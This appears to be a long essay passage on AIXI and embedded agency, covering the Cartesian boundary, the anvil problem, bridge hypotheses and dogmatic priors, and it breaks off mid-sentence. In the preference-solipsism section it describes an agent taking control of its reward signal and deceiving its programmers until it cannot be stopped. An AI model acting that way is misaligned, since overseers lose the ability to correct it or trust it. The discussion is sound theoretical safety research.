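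Even if a transformer could represent the right predictor, it might not learn it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) constructs transformer weights for computable distributions, but the construction doesn't show that training on ordinary text finds such weights. Another obstacle is that a transformer passes each symbol through a fixed number of layers, while a program may need a thousand steps in a row to produce its next symbol. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that a model can run more steps in sequence by writing out intermediate results before it answers, and that networks sometimes find shortcuts.

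A more modest claim, which could still be true and would be testable, is that a language model predicts nearly as well as the universal prior restricted to programs below a certain length and running time. To support it, researchers would have to choose a small universal machine before looking at the model, so that the choice can't favour the model. They would then have to show that the model's total loss on a program's output stays at most slightly above the program's length in bits as the output gets longer. The outputs should also be unlike anything in the training data, since a model can predict text well just by having seen similar text.

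The exact standard is easy to compute on a small scale. A language with seven instructions has only about 5.8 million programs of eight instructions, and an ordinary computer can run them all for 1,000 steps each in seconds or minutes. The weights of the programs that agree with a sequence so far then give this restricted prior's exact prediction, which can be compared with the model's prediction symbol by symbol.

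## The boundary between agent and environment

Computable agents based on AIXI, such as MC-AIXI-CTW, keep its assumption that the agent's choices come from outside the world it is learning about. This assumption is called the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Under this assumption, agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and percepts.

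Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but does not believe the game is simulating him. A real AI, by contrast, would run on a computer inside the world it acts on.

### Four assumptions in one formula

The boundary is easiest to find in the probability that a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ together produce a particular history:

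$$\pi(a_{1:t} \,\|\, e_{1:t-1})\;\cdot\;\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

The first factor is the probability that the policy chooses these actions when it receives these percepts, and the second is the probability that the environment produces those percepts. The policy's expected reward is the total reward in each history, weighted by this product and summed over all histories. Using this product means making four separate assumptions.

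One is that the policy is a fixed function that nothing in the environment can alter. An environment can change what the policy receives and what its actions achieve, but not which action it selects for a given history. Suppose that an agent can press a red button for a reward of 2 or a green one for a reward of 1. It then pulls a lever three times, and each pull to the right pays 1 while a pull to the left pays nothing. Pressing red also damages the agent's processor, so that it always pulls left afterwards. A planner that knows everything about the buttons and the lever, but assumes a fixed policy, expects three good pulls in either case. It values red at 5 and green at 4, presses red, and ends up with 2 instead of 4. (A hypothesis in which the lever stops working after red would give the right totals, but it describes a broken lever and not a damaged processor.)

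Actions and percepts are also assumed to be the only channels between the agent and its environment. The environment's factor depends on the agent only through $a_{1:t}$, and the policy's factor depends on the environment only through $e_{1:t-1}$. Real hardware has other connections. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a search algorithm had to produce a circuit that oscillates. The circuit it found used the tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant.

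The third assumption is that the agent's computing has no effect on the world. Neither factor depends on how long the agent takes to choose, how much electricity it uses or how much heat it gives off. The environment does not change until the agent acts. With the limits used in the earlier example, AIXItl would need 40 billion years to decide where to move its hand, but under the formula it would still get full credit for catching a ball.

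Finally, actions are inputs that no hypothesis predicts. Each hypothesis contains a separate distribution over percepts for every sequence of actions, which makes 1,024 distributions for ten steps with two possible actions. If the environment always returns the same percept, that percept has probability 1 after either action. The probabilities of the two action-percept pairs then add up to 2, so the universal mixture ξ is not a semimeasure over whole histories.

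AIXI changes the weights of its theories only in response to percepts, so it learns nothing about the world from the mere fact that it chose one action over another. Suppose two theories predict the same percepts, but the first also includes a model of the agent's computer that correctly predicts 20 choices between two actions. The second treats those choices as coin flips. An observer who started with even odds would favour the first theory by about a million to one after seeing the choices, while AIXI, starting from the same odds, would still consider the theories equally likely.

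A designer can drop one of these assumptions and keep others. A clock that runs while the agent computes would remove the third, but the agent could still plan as though nothing could alter its policy. Self-AIXI removes the fourth, since it learns to predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter point out that Self-AIXI's prior still treats agent and environment as independent, so it cannot use what it learns about one to infer how the other works.

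### Outside the game and inside it

In *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of the problem, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters. One of them, Alexei, plays a video game. He can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pictures, and he can hold every possible game in his head in full detail. He is uncertain only about which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself, and AIXI is a good model of how he works.

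Emmy lives in the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can improve herself, but parts of her may also start to work against the rest. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded, and they stress that these difficulties are connected. For example, a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her. It is then unclear whether her decision controls only her own body or the copies as well, so she no longer has a well-defined output channel.

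Alexei has an advantage because his actions are inputs to a function, so he can ask what would follow from any of them, including those he will not take. Emmy's own choice, however, is one more fact about the world. Suppose she can take either $5 or $10 and knows for certain that she will take the $5. Taking the $10 then has probability zero, so calculating its expected payoff with the usual formula for conditional expectation means dividing by zero.

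An agent that reasons by proof can choose the worse option because of its own reasoning. Suppose an agent choosing between 5 and 10 dollars takes the 5 if it can prove that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the 10. Consider the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the 5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. The agent can prove this fact by reasoning about its own program, and by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if it can prove that a proof of a statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5 dollars.

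The fourth assumption gives AIXI a clear way to compare actions. A theory of embedded agents has to provide another way to compare them.

### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI and reveals its choices. Suppose one of them did describe such a world, with a screen that always shows the action AIXI would choose next. After any history, that environment gives one percept a probability of 1 and all others 0. A program can approximate these probabilities from below, so it could run the approximations side by side until one passed 1/2, which would identify the percept with probability 1. The program could then read AIXI's next action from that percept, but no program can compute AIXI's actions.

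This does not put the rest of the world out of reach. Because actions are inputs, a hypothesis only has to describe how everything else responds to them. A computable world that responds to nothing but AIXI's actions is one of its hypotheses, even though no hypothesis describes the agent. The gap matters when something else in the world depends on AIXI's reasoning, like the screen, or a second AIXI that plays against the first. (Some proposed repairs enlarge the hypothesis class to cover such cases.)

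Making the agent computable closes this gap in principle, but AIXI's formula still treats the agent as separate from its environment. Suppose a computable agent plans with this formula and considers two hypotheses about the computer it runs on, which controls a robot arm. In the first, the computer's circuits determine how the arm moves, and the action that the hypothesis receives as input has no effect. In the second, the input moves the arm and the circuits do nothing useful. Both hypotheses predict the same percepts, because the circuits' output always matches the action the agent chooses.

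However, the first hypothesis gives every action the same value, because no input makes any difference, so it cancels out when the agent compares its options. The choice depends entirely on the second hypothesis, in which the circuits that compute the agent are useless. So even an agent with a correct description of its own hardware among its hypotheses would act on the incorrect one. More computing power would not change this, because the problem comes from treating actions as inputs.

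### Whether AIXItl includes itself

Some participants in online discussions have said that AIXItl includes itself in its hypothesis space, and others that it is too big to do so. Rob Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) that AIXItl is computable but too big to fit into its own space of small programs. The piece is a dialogue that presents his own position and that of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

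The disagreement comes partly from confusing programs that choose actions with programs that represent environments. AIXItl examines programs that choose actions, but it tests their claims against the full mixture ξ of environments. Some of those environments contain a computer running AIXItl, so in this sense AIXItl's hypotheses include worlds with AIXItl in them.

The programs that AIXItl examines are another matter. Each has time $t$ to choose an action, while AIXItl itself needs about $2^l \cdot t$. Raising $t$ does not help, because AIXItl's own running time rises in the same proportion. Its length is not the real obstacle. If the fixed instructions take 5,000 bits, adding the three limits takes perhaps another hundred, so the whole program fits easily when $l$ is 10,000. It is excluded because it is too slow. (A faster program might happen to choose the same actions, for instance if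 one candidate always made the highest claim, but it would not do so by AIXItl's method.)

None of the examined programs can therefore simulate AIXItl step by step in the time allowed, but they may still be able to reason about it. Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue, says that a small program can contain generalisations about larger ones, just as a brain can think about a galaxy. This seems right, so being too slow to simulate itself does not alone prevent AIXItl from taking account of its own existence. The boundary is a separate obstacle, because every environment in ξ receives AIXItl's actions from outside.

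### Three symptoms and the replies to them

Bensinger lists three signs that AIXI treats itself as separate from the world. He calls them immortalism, preference solipsism and a lack of self-improvement.

Immortalism means that AIXI expects its percepts to continue whatever happens to its hardware. People who see others die conclude that they can die too, because they regard themselves as the same kind of being. Bensinger argues that AIXI cannot draw this conclusion, because even if it learns everything about other machines, none of its hypotheses describes it as one of them.

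AIXI may not need the concept of death, however. Some of its hypotheses predict that after a certain event every observation will be blank and every reward zero. To an agent that values only reward, this is as bad as death. In the dialogue, Bensinger accepts that Solomonoff's predictor can expect endless zeros in simple cases, such as after the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6, 4. He doubts that AIXI would expect them after a long and varied life in which every earlier run of zeros had ended. This narrows the original claim from whether AIXI can represent such hypotheses to how much weight it gives them. Whether AIXI would destroy its own hardware depends on those weights and on what it has experienced.

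Preference solipsism means that AIXI values only its percepts, since the rewards in its formula are numbers that arrive through the input channel. Suppose a robot earns an average reward of 0.6 per step by assembling radios. It could instead spend ten steps without reward taking control of the reward signal, then give itself a reward of 1 at every later step. Over 100 steps, assembling radios earns 60 and controlling the signal earns 90, so the robot takes control of the signal. Soares and Fallenstein expect the same behavior from agents that do well on the Legg–Hutter score. They add that punishing such attempts would only give the agent a reason to deceive its programmers until it could no longer be stopped.

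This problem is serious, but it has little to do with the boundary. Reinforcement learners in general have the same incentive, and one that knew exactly which computer it ran on would only find the signal sooner. An agent outside the world also need not value percepts, because a designer could replace the sum of rewards with a function that scores the hidden state of each hypothetical world.

Writing such a function is hard. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent meant to produce as much diamond as possible. To score a hypothesis, the function would have to find the carbon atoms in the memory of an arbitrary program, which might represent the world in terms of quantum physics and contain no atoms. They call this the ontology identification problem. It arises for embedded agents too, so removing the boundary would not solve it.

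The lack of self-improvement follows much more directly from the boundary. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer to a multiplication problem, and with its present hardware it gets half of them right. Installing a better processor takes one step without reward, after which the agent gets every answer right. Over 100 steps, the upgrade would raise its total from 50 to 99. But expected reward in AIXI's formula is calculated as if the agent will choose the best action at every later step, with or without the upgrade. The formula therefore gives a total of 100 without the upgrade and 99 with it, which favors not upgrading.

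More experience would not correct the mistake, because AIXI's hypotheses are only about how the world rewards each answer. The upgrade changes which answers the agent gives and leaves those rewards unchanged.

AIXI itself has no need to improve its calculations, since it already takes the best action by its own standards. It can also learn the value of a stronger arm or a better camera, because these change what its actions achieve or what it observes. But these points defend AIXI only as an ideal. Every agent that people can build makes mistakes in its calculations, and the formula assigns no value to making fewer of them.

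Xia suggests rewarding the agent whenever it does something that looks like an upgrade. Bensinger answers that this would teach it which actions make people press the reward button, rather than which changes improve its reasoning. These would differ whenever the agent found an improvement that its programmers did not recognise, or a useless change that impressed them. Of the three symptoms, this is the best evidence that the boundary itself does harm, because it follows directly from the assumption that the policy is fixed.

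### Bridge hypotheses

As a remedy, Bensinger proposes giving agents beliefs about how their experiences relate to the physical world. He calls these beliefs bridge hypotheses, and *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) explains them with an imaginary agent named Cai. Cai sees four colours at a time, each cyan, magenta or yellow, and tries to predict the next four. It assumes that the world is a three-by-three grid of tiles, each white, black or grey, and that Cai itself is the centre tile. The four colours show the tiles below, to the left, above and to the right.

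Two theories fit everything that Cai has seen:

| | How tiles appear to Cai | How tiles change |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | Black looks cyan, white yellow and grey magenta | Two rules, each with an exception |
| Theory B | The same, except that a grey tile above Cai looks cyan | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |

Theory B has simpler physics because it has a more complicated bridge. The two theories imply different arrangements of tiles and different future colours, so Cai needs a way to weigh them.

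Cai has to weigh both the simplicity of its world model and the simplicity of the bridges that link that model to its experiences. If complicated bridges carried no penalty, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of the apricot's atoms to some complex experience. If only the simplest bridges were allowed, Cai would conclude that the world consists of objects exactly like its own experiences.

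According to Bensinger, AIXI uses a fixed rule instead of beliefs about how its percepts relate to the world. The rule is that its percepts are whatever the environment's program outputs. AIXI can consider many programs, but it cannot consider hypotheses about which physical process its percepts correspond to.

A defender of AIXI can reply that the programs already contain bridges. One program might simulate a whole physical world, find a particular camera in it and print what the camera records. Its length includes both the laws of that world and the instructions for finding and reading the camera, so the prior penalizes complexity in both. If theory A needed 60 bits for its physics and 10 for its bridge, while theory B needed 35 and 25, B would be ten bits shorter and would start with about a thousand times the weight.

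This reply largely answers the objection about percepts. It may even improve on separate bridge hypotheses, because a single program draws no line between physical hypotheses and bridges. Bensinger himself calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward" in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), and he worries that making the line permanent could lead designers to penalize one kind too heavily or too lightly relative to the other.

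The reply leaves out the link between the agent's reasoning and the hardware that performs it. A program can specify where percepts leave the simulated world and where actions enter it, and it can describe the processor between them in full detail. But it cannot make that processor the source of the actions the agent is considering, because the program receives those actions as input.

Xia also replies that any reasoner with better beliefs about its own hardware would presumably be computable, so AIXI's mixture already includes its predictions. If the reasoner's program is 1,000 bits long, AIXI's total loss in predicting percepts exceeds the reasoner's by at most about 1,000 bits. Bensinger objects that simpler programs can fit the same past but predict different results from a change to the hardware. AIXI would have no reason to trust the better reasoner until it had seen those programs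 fail.

Both points are correct, but the guarantee offers little protection here. It limits the total loss over the agent's whole history, and a single mistake adds little to that total. If AIXI assigns a probability of only 1 per cent to the true result of a change to its hardware, it loses fewer than 7 of the 1,000 bits, but that one mistake may still deprive it of all future reward.

Nobody had formalised Bensinger's proposal at the time. Soares and Fallenstein call a formal version naturalised induction, and say it would have to specify which environments contain a given algorithm, how to measure the simplicity of those environments, and how to score the agent. Even the first of these is difficult, as the apricot example suggests. Whether an apricot contains the algorithm depends on which bridges one accepts, and almost anything contains it under a sufficiently contrived bridge.

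### Software and the hardware that interprets it

Michael Timothy Bennett makes a related criticism of what he calls computational dualism. In his account, software and hardware take the places of mind and body, and the mistake is to treat software as though it had a behaviour of its own, when what it does depends on the hardware that interprets it. The program 10 made the toy machine at the beginning print 0101…, but another machine could respond to the same two bits by printing only 1s. Calling a program intelligent without naming the machine therefore leaves out part of what produces the behaviour. AIXI is open to this criticism because its weights depend on the choice of universal machine. Once that choice and the rule for breaking ties are fixed, however, AIXI's policy is a definite function from histories to actions, and hardware cannot change it. Hardware does determine whether a real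 computer keeps computing the function when it overheats, wears out or loses power, and AIXI's formula has no term for any of these.

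## The anvil problem

The best-known objection to AIXI, known as the anvil problem, is that it would eventually destroy its own hardware. In 2008 a blog reader claimed that AIXItl would be a working AI given unlimited computing time. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that both AIXI and AIXItl would at some point drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens". He argued that some hypothesis would predict a reward for doing so, and that neither agent could represent the possibility that an event in the outside world might change its own computation.

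AIXI has no head, and no real hardware could run it, so the charge needs a thought experiment. Imagine a robot with a camera, an arm and an impossible chip that computes AIXI's actions exactly. If an anvil crushes the chip, the robot will never again carry out an action that AIXI chose. Spelled out, the argument goes as follows:

1. None of AIXI's hypotheses describes an event that changes the computation behind AIXI's actions.
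2. AIXI therefore cannot represent the destruction of its chip for what it is.
3. Nothing that AIXI observes before the anvil falls corrects this.
4. Sooner or later, dropping the anvil looks worth trying.
5. So AIXI eventually drops it.

Yudkowsky also said that AIXI's mathematics assumes the agent can always recover its losses, but AIXI's definition contains no such assumption. Its hypotheses include a world in which one wrong step ends all reward forever. Some guarantees for learning agents do require that every mistake can be undone, and those guarantees fail in a world where an anvil can destroy the agent.

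### Whether AIXI can represent a crushed chip

The opening premise is true, because AIXI's formula treats the policy as a fixed function. But AIXI can still judge the anvil correctly if it predicts the right rewards, and many of its hypotheses do so. Some predict blank percepts and zero reward after the impact. Others stop producing percepts altogether. If rewards are never negative, both futures add nothing to the expected total. (*Death as missing probability* is a natural reading of the second kind, and *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) develops it formally.)

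Bensinger showed a draft of *The Problem with AIXI* to three AIXI specialists and published their comments without names. One saw no real difference between receiving no more observations and seeing black forever with the worst possible reward. The same specialist described an environment in which one action has the effect of another from step 718 on. AIXI would believe it had moved its left arm but would see its right arm move. If a program can compute the change, this environment belongs to AIXI's class.

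Bensinger objects that AIXI would give too little weight to hypotheses that predict its own death. In the dialogue, Xia suggests adding a special symbol for death to the output of AIXI's hypotheses. Bensinger answers that a program that prints the past followed by endless death symbols will always be longer than some program that prints the same past and then carries on as before. He compares AIXI's situation to that of a person who has been burned and cut by a toaster all morning, but has no reason to think that the universe will end at the next attempt to make toast.

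Cole Wyeth pointed out in a comment that AIXI doesn't need the extra symbol, since some programs in its class already run forever without printing anything more. He added that such a program can be the most plausible hypothesis.

What a program predicts after the anvil lands depends on how it produces the percepts. Suppose a program simulates the whole room and reads the percepts off the wire between the camera and the chip. After the impact the wire carries no signal, so the same instructions produce blank percepts without a special rule for death. To predict more pictures, the program would need extra instructions for finding them somewhere else. But another program might simulate only the room and a viewpoint within it, with no wire or chip. Its pictures would continue after the impact, and it might be shorter than the first program.

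Two commenters on *The Problem with AIXI* disagreed about this point. One, writing as Cyan, thought that hypotheses in which experience outlasts the chip are longer because they have to treat one piece of the universe as special. The other replied that every hypothesis has to single out that piece, because AIXI's inputs arrive there. The extra length is common to all hypotheses that simulate the chip, so it favours none of them. Neither side has shown which prediction about the anvil takes fewer bits in general.

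### When dropping the anvil looks worthwhile

AIXI explores only when it expects doing so to bring more reward. In the example with two levers, it tried the uncertain lever only when enough steps remained to use what it learned. Anyone who claims that AIXI would drop the anvil therefore has to explain why it would expect more reward from dropping it.

Some other agents do have to try everything. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment of its class. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that such an agent must explore so thoroughly that it either gets destroyed or ends up unable to cause its own destruction. The second outcome counts as incapacity because a person or an autopilot that cannot cause a crash has lost most of its ordinary abilities. The theorem assumes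 that the agent is never guaranteed near-maximal reward forever, since that guarantee would let it stop exploring.

AIXI lacks this kind of optimality, so the theorem does not apply to it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that BayesExp, the agent with added exploration, must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Yudkowsky's description fits BayesExp better than AIXI. The specialist who described the swapped arms called AIXI's lack of a guarantee a blessing, because AIXI explores no more than its expected reward justifies.

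To see when AIXI would drop the anvil, suppose that the robot sorts scrap metal and earns 0.5 a step. The casing of its chip blocks half of the conveyor belt. If the robot crushes the casing and its percepts continue, it will earn 0.9 a step. If they do not continue, it will earn nothing. Let $p$ be the weight that AIXI gives to its percepts continuing. It drops the anvil only if

$$0.9\,p > 0.5, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \tfrac{5}{9}.$$

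In general, the threshold is the present reward divided by the promised one. A robot that earned 0.8 a step would need $p$ above 8/9, while one that earned 0.09 would need $p$ above 1/10. AIXI therefore accepts worse odds the less it currently earns, and will take almost any gamble if it earns almost nothing.

If the robot can find a safe test, AIXI's own reason to explore would lead it to run that test before lifting the anvil. Suppose that 100 steps remain and $p$ is 0.6. Dropping the anvil at once is worth 54 and leaving it alone is worth 50. A test that takes one step without reward and reveals whether the robot's percepts would continue after the drop is worth about 73, because the robot then earns 0.9 a step if they would and 0.5 if they would not.

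Even with a sensible prior, AIXItl could drop the anvil where AIXI would not, because it compares only the values that can be justified in time for its candidate programs. If $p$ is 0.5, dropping the anvil is worth 45 over 100 steps and leaving it alone is worth 50. But suppose the highest value that can be justified is 40 for a program that drops it and only 30 for one that leaves it alone. AIXItl then follows the program that drops it.

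### What experience can teach it

Experience cannot always correct $p$. Let $C$ be a hypothesis on which percepts continue after the impact and $S$ one on which they stop. After a history $h$, the ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{w_C(h)}{w_S(h)} = \frac{w_C}{w_S}\cdot\frac{P_C(h)}{P_S(h)}$$

where $P_C(h)$ and $P_S(h)$ are the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the percepts so far. If the hypotheses agree about everything before the anvil falls, the last fraction is always 1 and the ratio never changes. A difference of a single bit in program length can then decide the matter. If $C$ is one bit shorter, $p$ is 2/3 and the robot drops the anvil. If $S$ is one bit shorter, $p$ is 1/3 and it does not. A million steps of sorting scrap make no difference.

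Partial damage can change $p$, because it lets AIXI test hypotheses that disagree about the hardware. Suppose AIXI starts with 99 per cent of its weight on the hypothesis that its percepts do not depend on the chip, and 1 per cent on the hypothesis that they do. Engineers disconnect one of the chip's input circuits, and part of the picture goes dark until they reconnect it. This outcome had a probability of 1 under the hypothesis that the chip matters, and 1/2 under the other. Each such test halves the odds that the chip does not matter. After six tests the odds are 99 to 64, so $p$ is about 0.61 and the robot would still drop the anvil. After the seventh, $p$ is about 0.44 and the robot would not drop it.

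Another hypothesis could agree with all seven tests and still predict that crushing the whole chip does no harm. Bensinger compares this to the belief that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction frees it for a better place. No test short of the anvil can rule this hypothesis out, so its weight depends on how many extra bits the exception for the whole chip takes. If it takes ten bits, the hypothesis has only about a thousandth of the weight of the same hypothesis without the exception. Bensinger believes there will always be simpler programs that match the past but make wrong predictions about the hardware, though he gives no calculation. A single rule for all damage usually seems shorter than the same rule with an exception, but the choice of universal machine can make the rule with the exception shorter.

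A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* proposed a case in which AIXI approaches total destruction gradually. AIXI runs on several linked machines in different cities, and whenever one breaks, it loses its percepts from that city and its ability to act there. If there are five machines and each contributes 0.1 to the reward at each step, two accidents lower the reward from 0.5 to 0.4 and then to 0.3. The obvious continuation is that the reward will be zero once the last machine breaks. Bensinger accepts that Solomonoff's predictor could expect endless zeros after a similar falling series of numbers. The commenter allowed that AIXI might still act unreasonably in other cases, such as by cutting the cables between its machines.

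Tampering with memory is harder to learn from. If AIXI damages its memory and forgets that it did so, the experience teaches it nothing. Interference with the choice of actions poses a similar problem, because AIXI's history records the altered action as though AIXI had chosen it. (A changed version of AIXI, which works out what it would have chosen, can learn from such interference.)

### Fatal mistakes by other learners

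Several critics replied to Bensinger that irreversible mistakes threaten anyone who learns by trial and error, whether or not the learner can represent itself. A person playing a video game with a single life may press an unfamiliar button and lose the game, even though the person is outside it. Conversely, an agent that knew exactly which chip it ran on might still drop the anvil on it if the agent had never learned what heavy objects do to chips. Cyan remarked that his children would have died or been seriously injured long ago without their parents' precautions.

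Bensinger accepts that a model of oneself is not enough for safety, but he distinguishes mistakes caused by too little data from those caused by a bad prior. A newborn child doesn't know that anvils are dangerous but can find out. If AIXI's prior is at fault, AIXI might drop the anvil even after watching a thousand machines break. He writes that if AIXI eventually forms a conception of death, his criticism is "very wrong".

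People learn that they can die by seeing others die. Bensinger illustrates why AIXI might not by imagining a meeting between two physically identical AIXI machines. Neither could fully understand the other or apply what it learned about the other's computation to its own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment that also runs AIXI falls outside the agent's hypothesis class.

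One commenter tried to repair the example with several AIXItl machines in a room. Each has a mirror and can read the others' observations and rewards. If an anvil crushes one, the rest receive garbage from it. They might infer that the same process produces all their percepts and that they should avoid anvils. Another commenter objected that the crushed machine's fate is just another percept for the survivors, whose own percepts continue.

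The objection leaves out how a short program would explain the percepts. Suppose the rule for how a robot's camera and wiring respond to damage takes 500 bits, and specifying a particular robot takes 20. A program that uses the same rule for two robots needs 540 bits, while a program with a separate rule for each needs 1,000. Once one robot has gone silent under an anvil, the shared rule predicts that the other would go silent under one too. The surviving robot can therefore learn what an anvil would do to its percepts without putting itself in the same category as the crushed one.

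Because AIXI is uncomputable, none of its hypotheses can predict its twin's actions exactly. But a hypothesis can treat those actions as random and still predict the anvil's effect correctly. The hypothesis has to predict the twin's actions, while it receives AIXI's own actions as input, but this difference need not affect the prediction that a crushed camera sends no pictures. So AIXI can learn something from other machines' deaths, though less directly than people can. How much it learns again depends on the weights.

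### Pain, training and souls

Xia takes up Hutter's suggestion that a person could watch AIXI and control its reward, so that it wouldn't have to learn about the danger of anvils on its own. The trainer would lower the reward slightly whenever AIXI began to lift the anvil, and raise it as AIXI backed away from the rim of a volcano. The lower reward would work like pain, which deters people from harming themselves before they understand the danger.

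Bensinger replies that such training teaches AIXI what its trainers think is dangerous, so it may not fear dangers they would overlook. A small punishment may also be too weak. If 100 steps remain and $p$ is 0.6, dropping the anvil is worth 54 and leaving it alone is worth 50, so any expected penalty above 4 is enough to prevent the drop. If $p$ is 0.9, dropping it is worth 81, and the expected penalty must exceed 31, the robot's reward for 62 steps of sorting scrap. Bensinger suggests that the feared punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still collect. Fear of it might then dominate the agent's behavior.

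AIXI could also notice that punishments come only when a person's hand is near the button. With the person gone, it might walk up to a cliff to test whether it would still be punished, and find that it was not. Keeping AIXI away from cliffs would not help if its job were to rescue climbers.

The specialist who discussed the swapped arms was more hopeful. Trainers could begin as parents do, by giving very low rewards for dangerous experiments and using some deception. AIXI might then settle on a model of the world that fit everything it saw but would prove false if it acted differently. Since AIXI isn't guaranteed to eventually find the best policy, this could in principle work indefinitely, though the specialist expected it to be very hard in practice. A pessimistic variant of AIXI might be easier to control, but it would need an occasional push to act.

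Bensinger expects AIXI to test the trainers' threats, and the specialist thinks it may never do so. Both outcomes are possible, because AIXI tests a threat only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. A trainer can't predict which will happen without knowing AIXI's prior.

Hutter has a simpler reply to the whole problem. According to Wyeth, he maintains that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, because people long believed in souls separate from their bodies and mostly got along fine. Wyeth also reports, in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, that Hutter thinks AIXI would learn about its body by watching its own actions through its camera, much as a person writing a note can see the pen and the hand that holds it. It would form a model of its hardware this way, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores the actions.

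The comparison with people shows that someone can hold a false theory of the mind and still avoid harm. But people who believed in souls also felt pain and feared heights, and many of their religions forbade suicide. Even those who expected a better life after death usually tried to stay alive. AIXI has none of these protections unless its prior or training supplies them. Hutter's account of the camera is a better defence because AIXI could use the evidence it describes. But the anvil crushes the part he exempts, and AIXI would have to infer that part's importance from what happens to the rest.

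### Dogmatic priors

So far the answer has depended on the weights of AIXI's hypotheses, which depend on the choice of universal machine. That choice can matter a great deal, because Leike and Hutter proved that for almost any behaviour, some legitimate universal mixture makes AIXI adopt it. They call the prior behind such a mixture dogmatic.

Take any computable policy $\pi$ and build an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. From the first departure on, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Now combine the two into a new mixture:

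$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every environment in AIXI's class still has positive weight, so $\xi'$ is also a universal mixture. While the agent follows $\pi$, the environment $\nu$ and the old mixture $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so the agent cannot tell them apart from experience, and the weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI remains about 99 per cent sure that any departure from $\pi$ leads to hell.

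With rewards between 0 and 1, departing from $\pi$ is therefore worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is slightly less than $\varepsilon$, so AIXI follows $\pi$ whenever doing so is worth more than $\varepsilon$ under ξ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture.

For the robot, let $\pi$ be the policy of sorting scrap and never touching the anvil. A suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow $\pi$ as long as the expected reward from sorting scrap exceeds $\varepsilon$. Another dogmatic prior makes AIXI sort scrap for 99 steps and drop the anvil at the hundredth, because under that prior, sparing the chip almost certainly leads to hell. Here $\varepsilon$ has to be small enough for all histories up to that point. Such a value always exists, since there are only finitely many such histories and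 the expected reward under ξ is positive after each one. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the result covers every policy, computable or not.

Leike and Hutter also describe a universal machine that makes AIXI indifferent to its actions. Each program for this machine begins with a string of random bits that determines which of the agent's first $m$ actions get reversed. All patterns of reversal are equally likely, so dropping the anvil and leaving it alone have the same expected result. If AIXI's lifetime is $m$ steps, every policy is optimal, and what happens to the chip depends on the rule for breaking ties.

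Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine. A difference of this size adds at most a small constant to the total error of Solomonoff's predictor, but it can determine every action AIXI takes. One could require short translations in both directions between a proposed machine and some reference machine, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

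Whether AIXI would drop an anvil on its head therefore depends on the universal machine and the robot's experience. The fact that it would with some machines doesn't show that the Cartesian boundary is to blame, because dogmatic priors can also cause behavior unrelated to the boundary, such as always turning left. Leike and Hutter note that the problem of dogmatic priors affects Bayesian agents that learn from rewards in general, so even an agent that knew which chip computed it could have a prior that made it destroy the chip.

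A critic would have to show, to sustain the charge, that AIXI gives too much weight to surviving the impact on every reasonable machine, even after plenty of experience with damaged hardware. Nobody has proved this. Wyeth and Hutter set out in 2025 to formalise the failures commonly attributed to AIXI, but their theorems concern how well a modified agent predicts its percepts, not whether AIXI destroys itself. Hutter is confident that AIXI would spare its chip, but that is also unproved. For the scrap-sorting robot, a proof would have to show that experience brings $p$ below 5/9 before the robot lifts the anvil.

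## Death as missing probability

Some programs in AIXI's mixture print percepts up to a certain point, then keep running without printing anything more. For the robot with the anvil, such a program might reproduce every percept up to the impact and then stop printing. If AIXI gives a quarter of its weight to programs like this and the rest to programs that keep printing, its probabilities for the percept after the impact add up to only 3/4. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this missing probability, here 1/4, is AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die.

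### Two definitions of death

Let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ the agent's next action. In an environment $\nu$, the missing probability is

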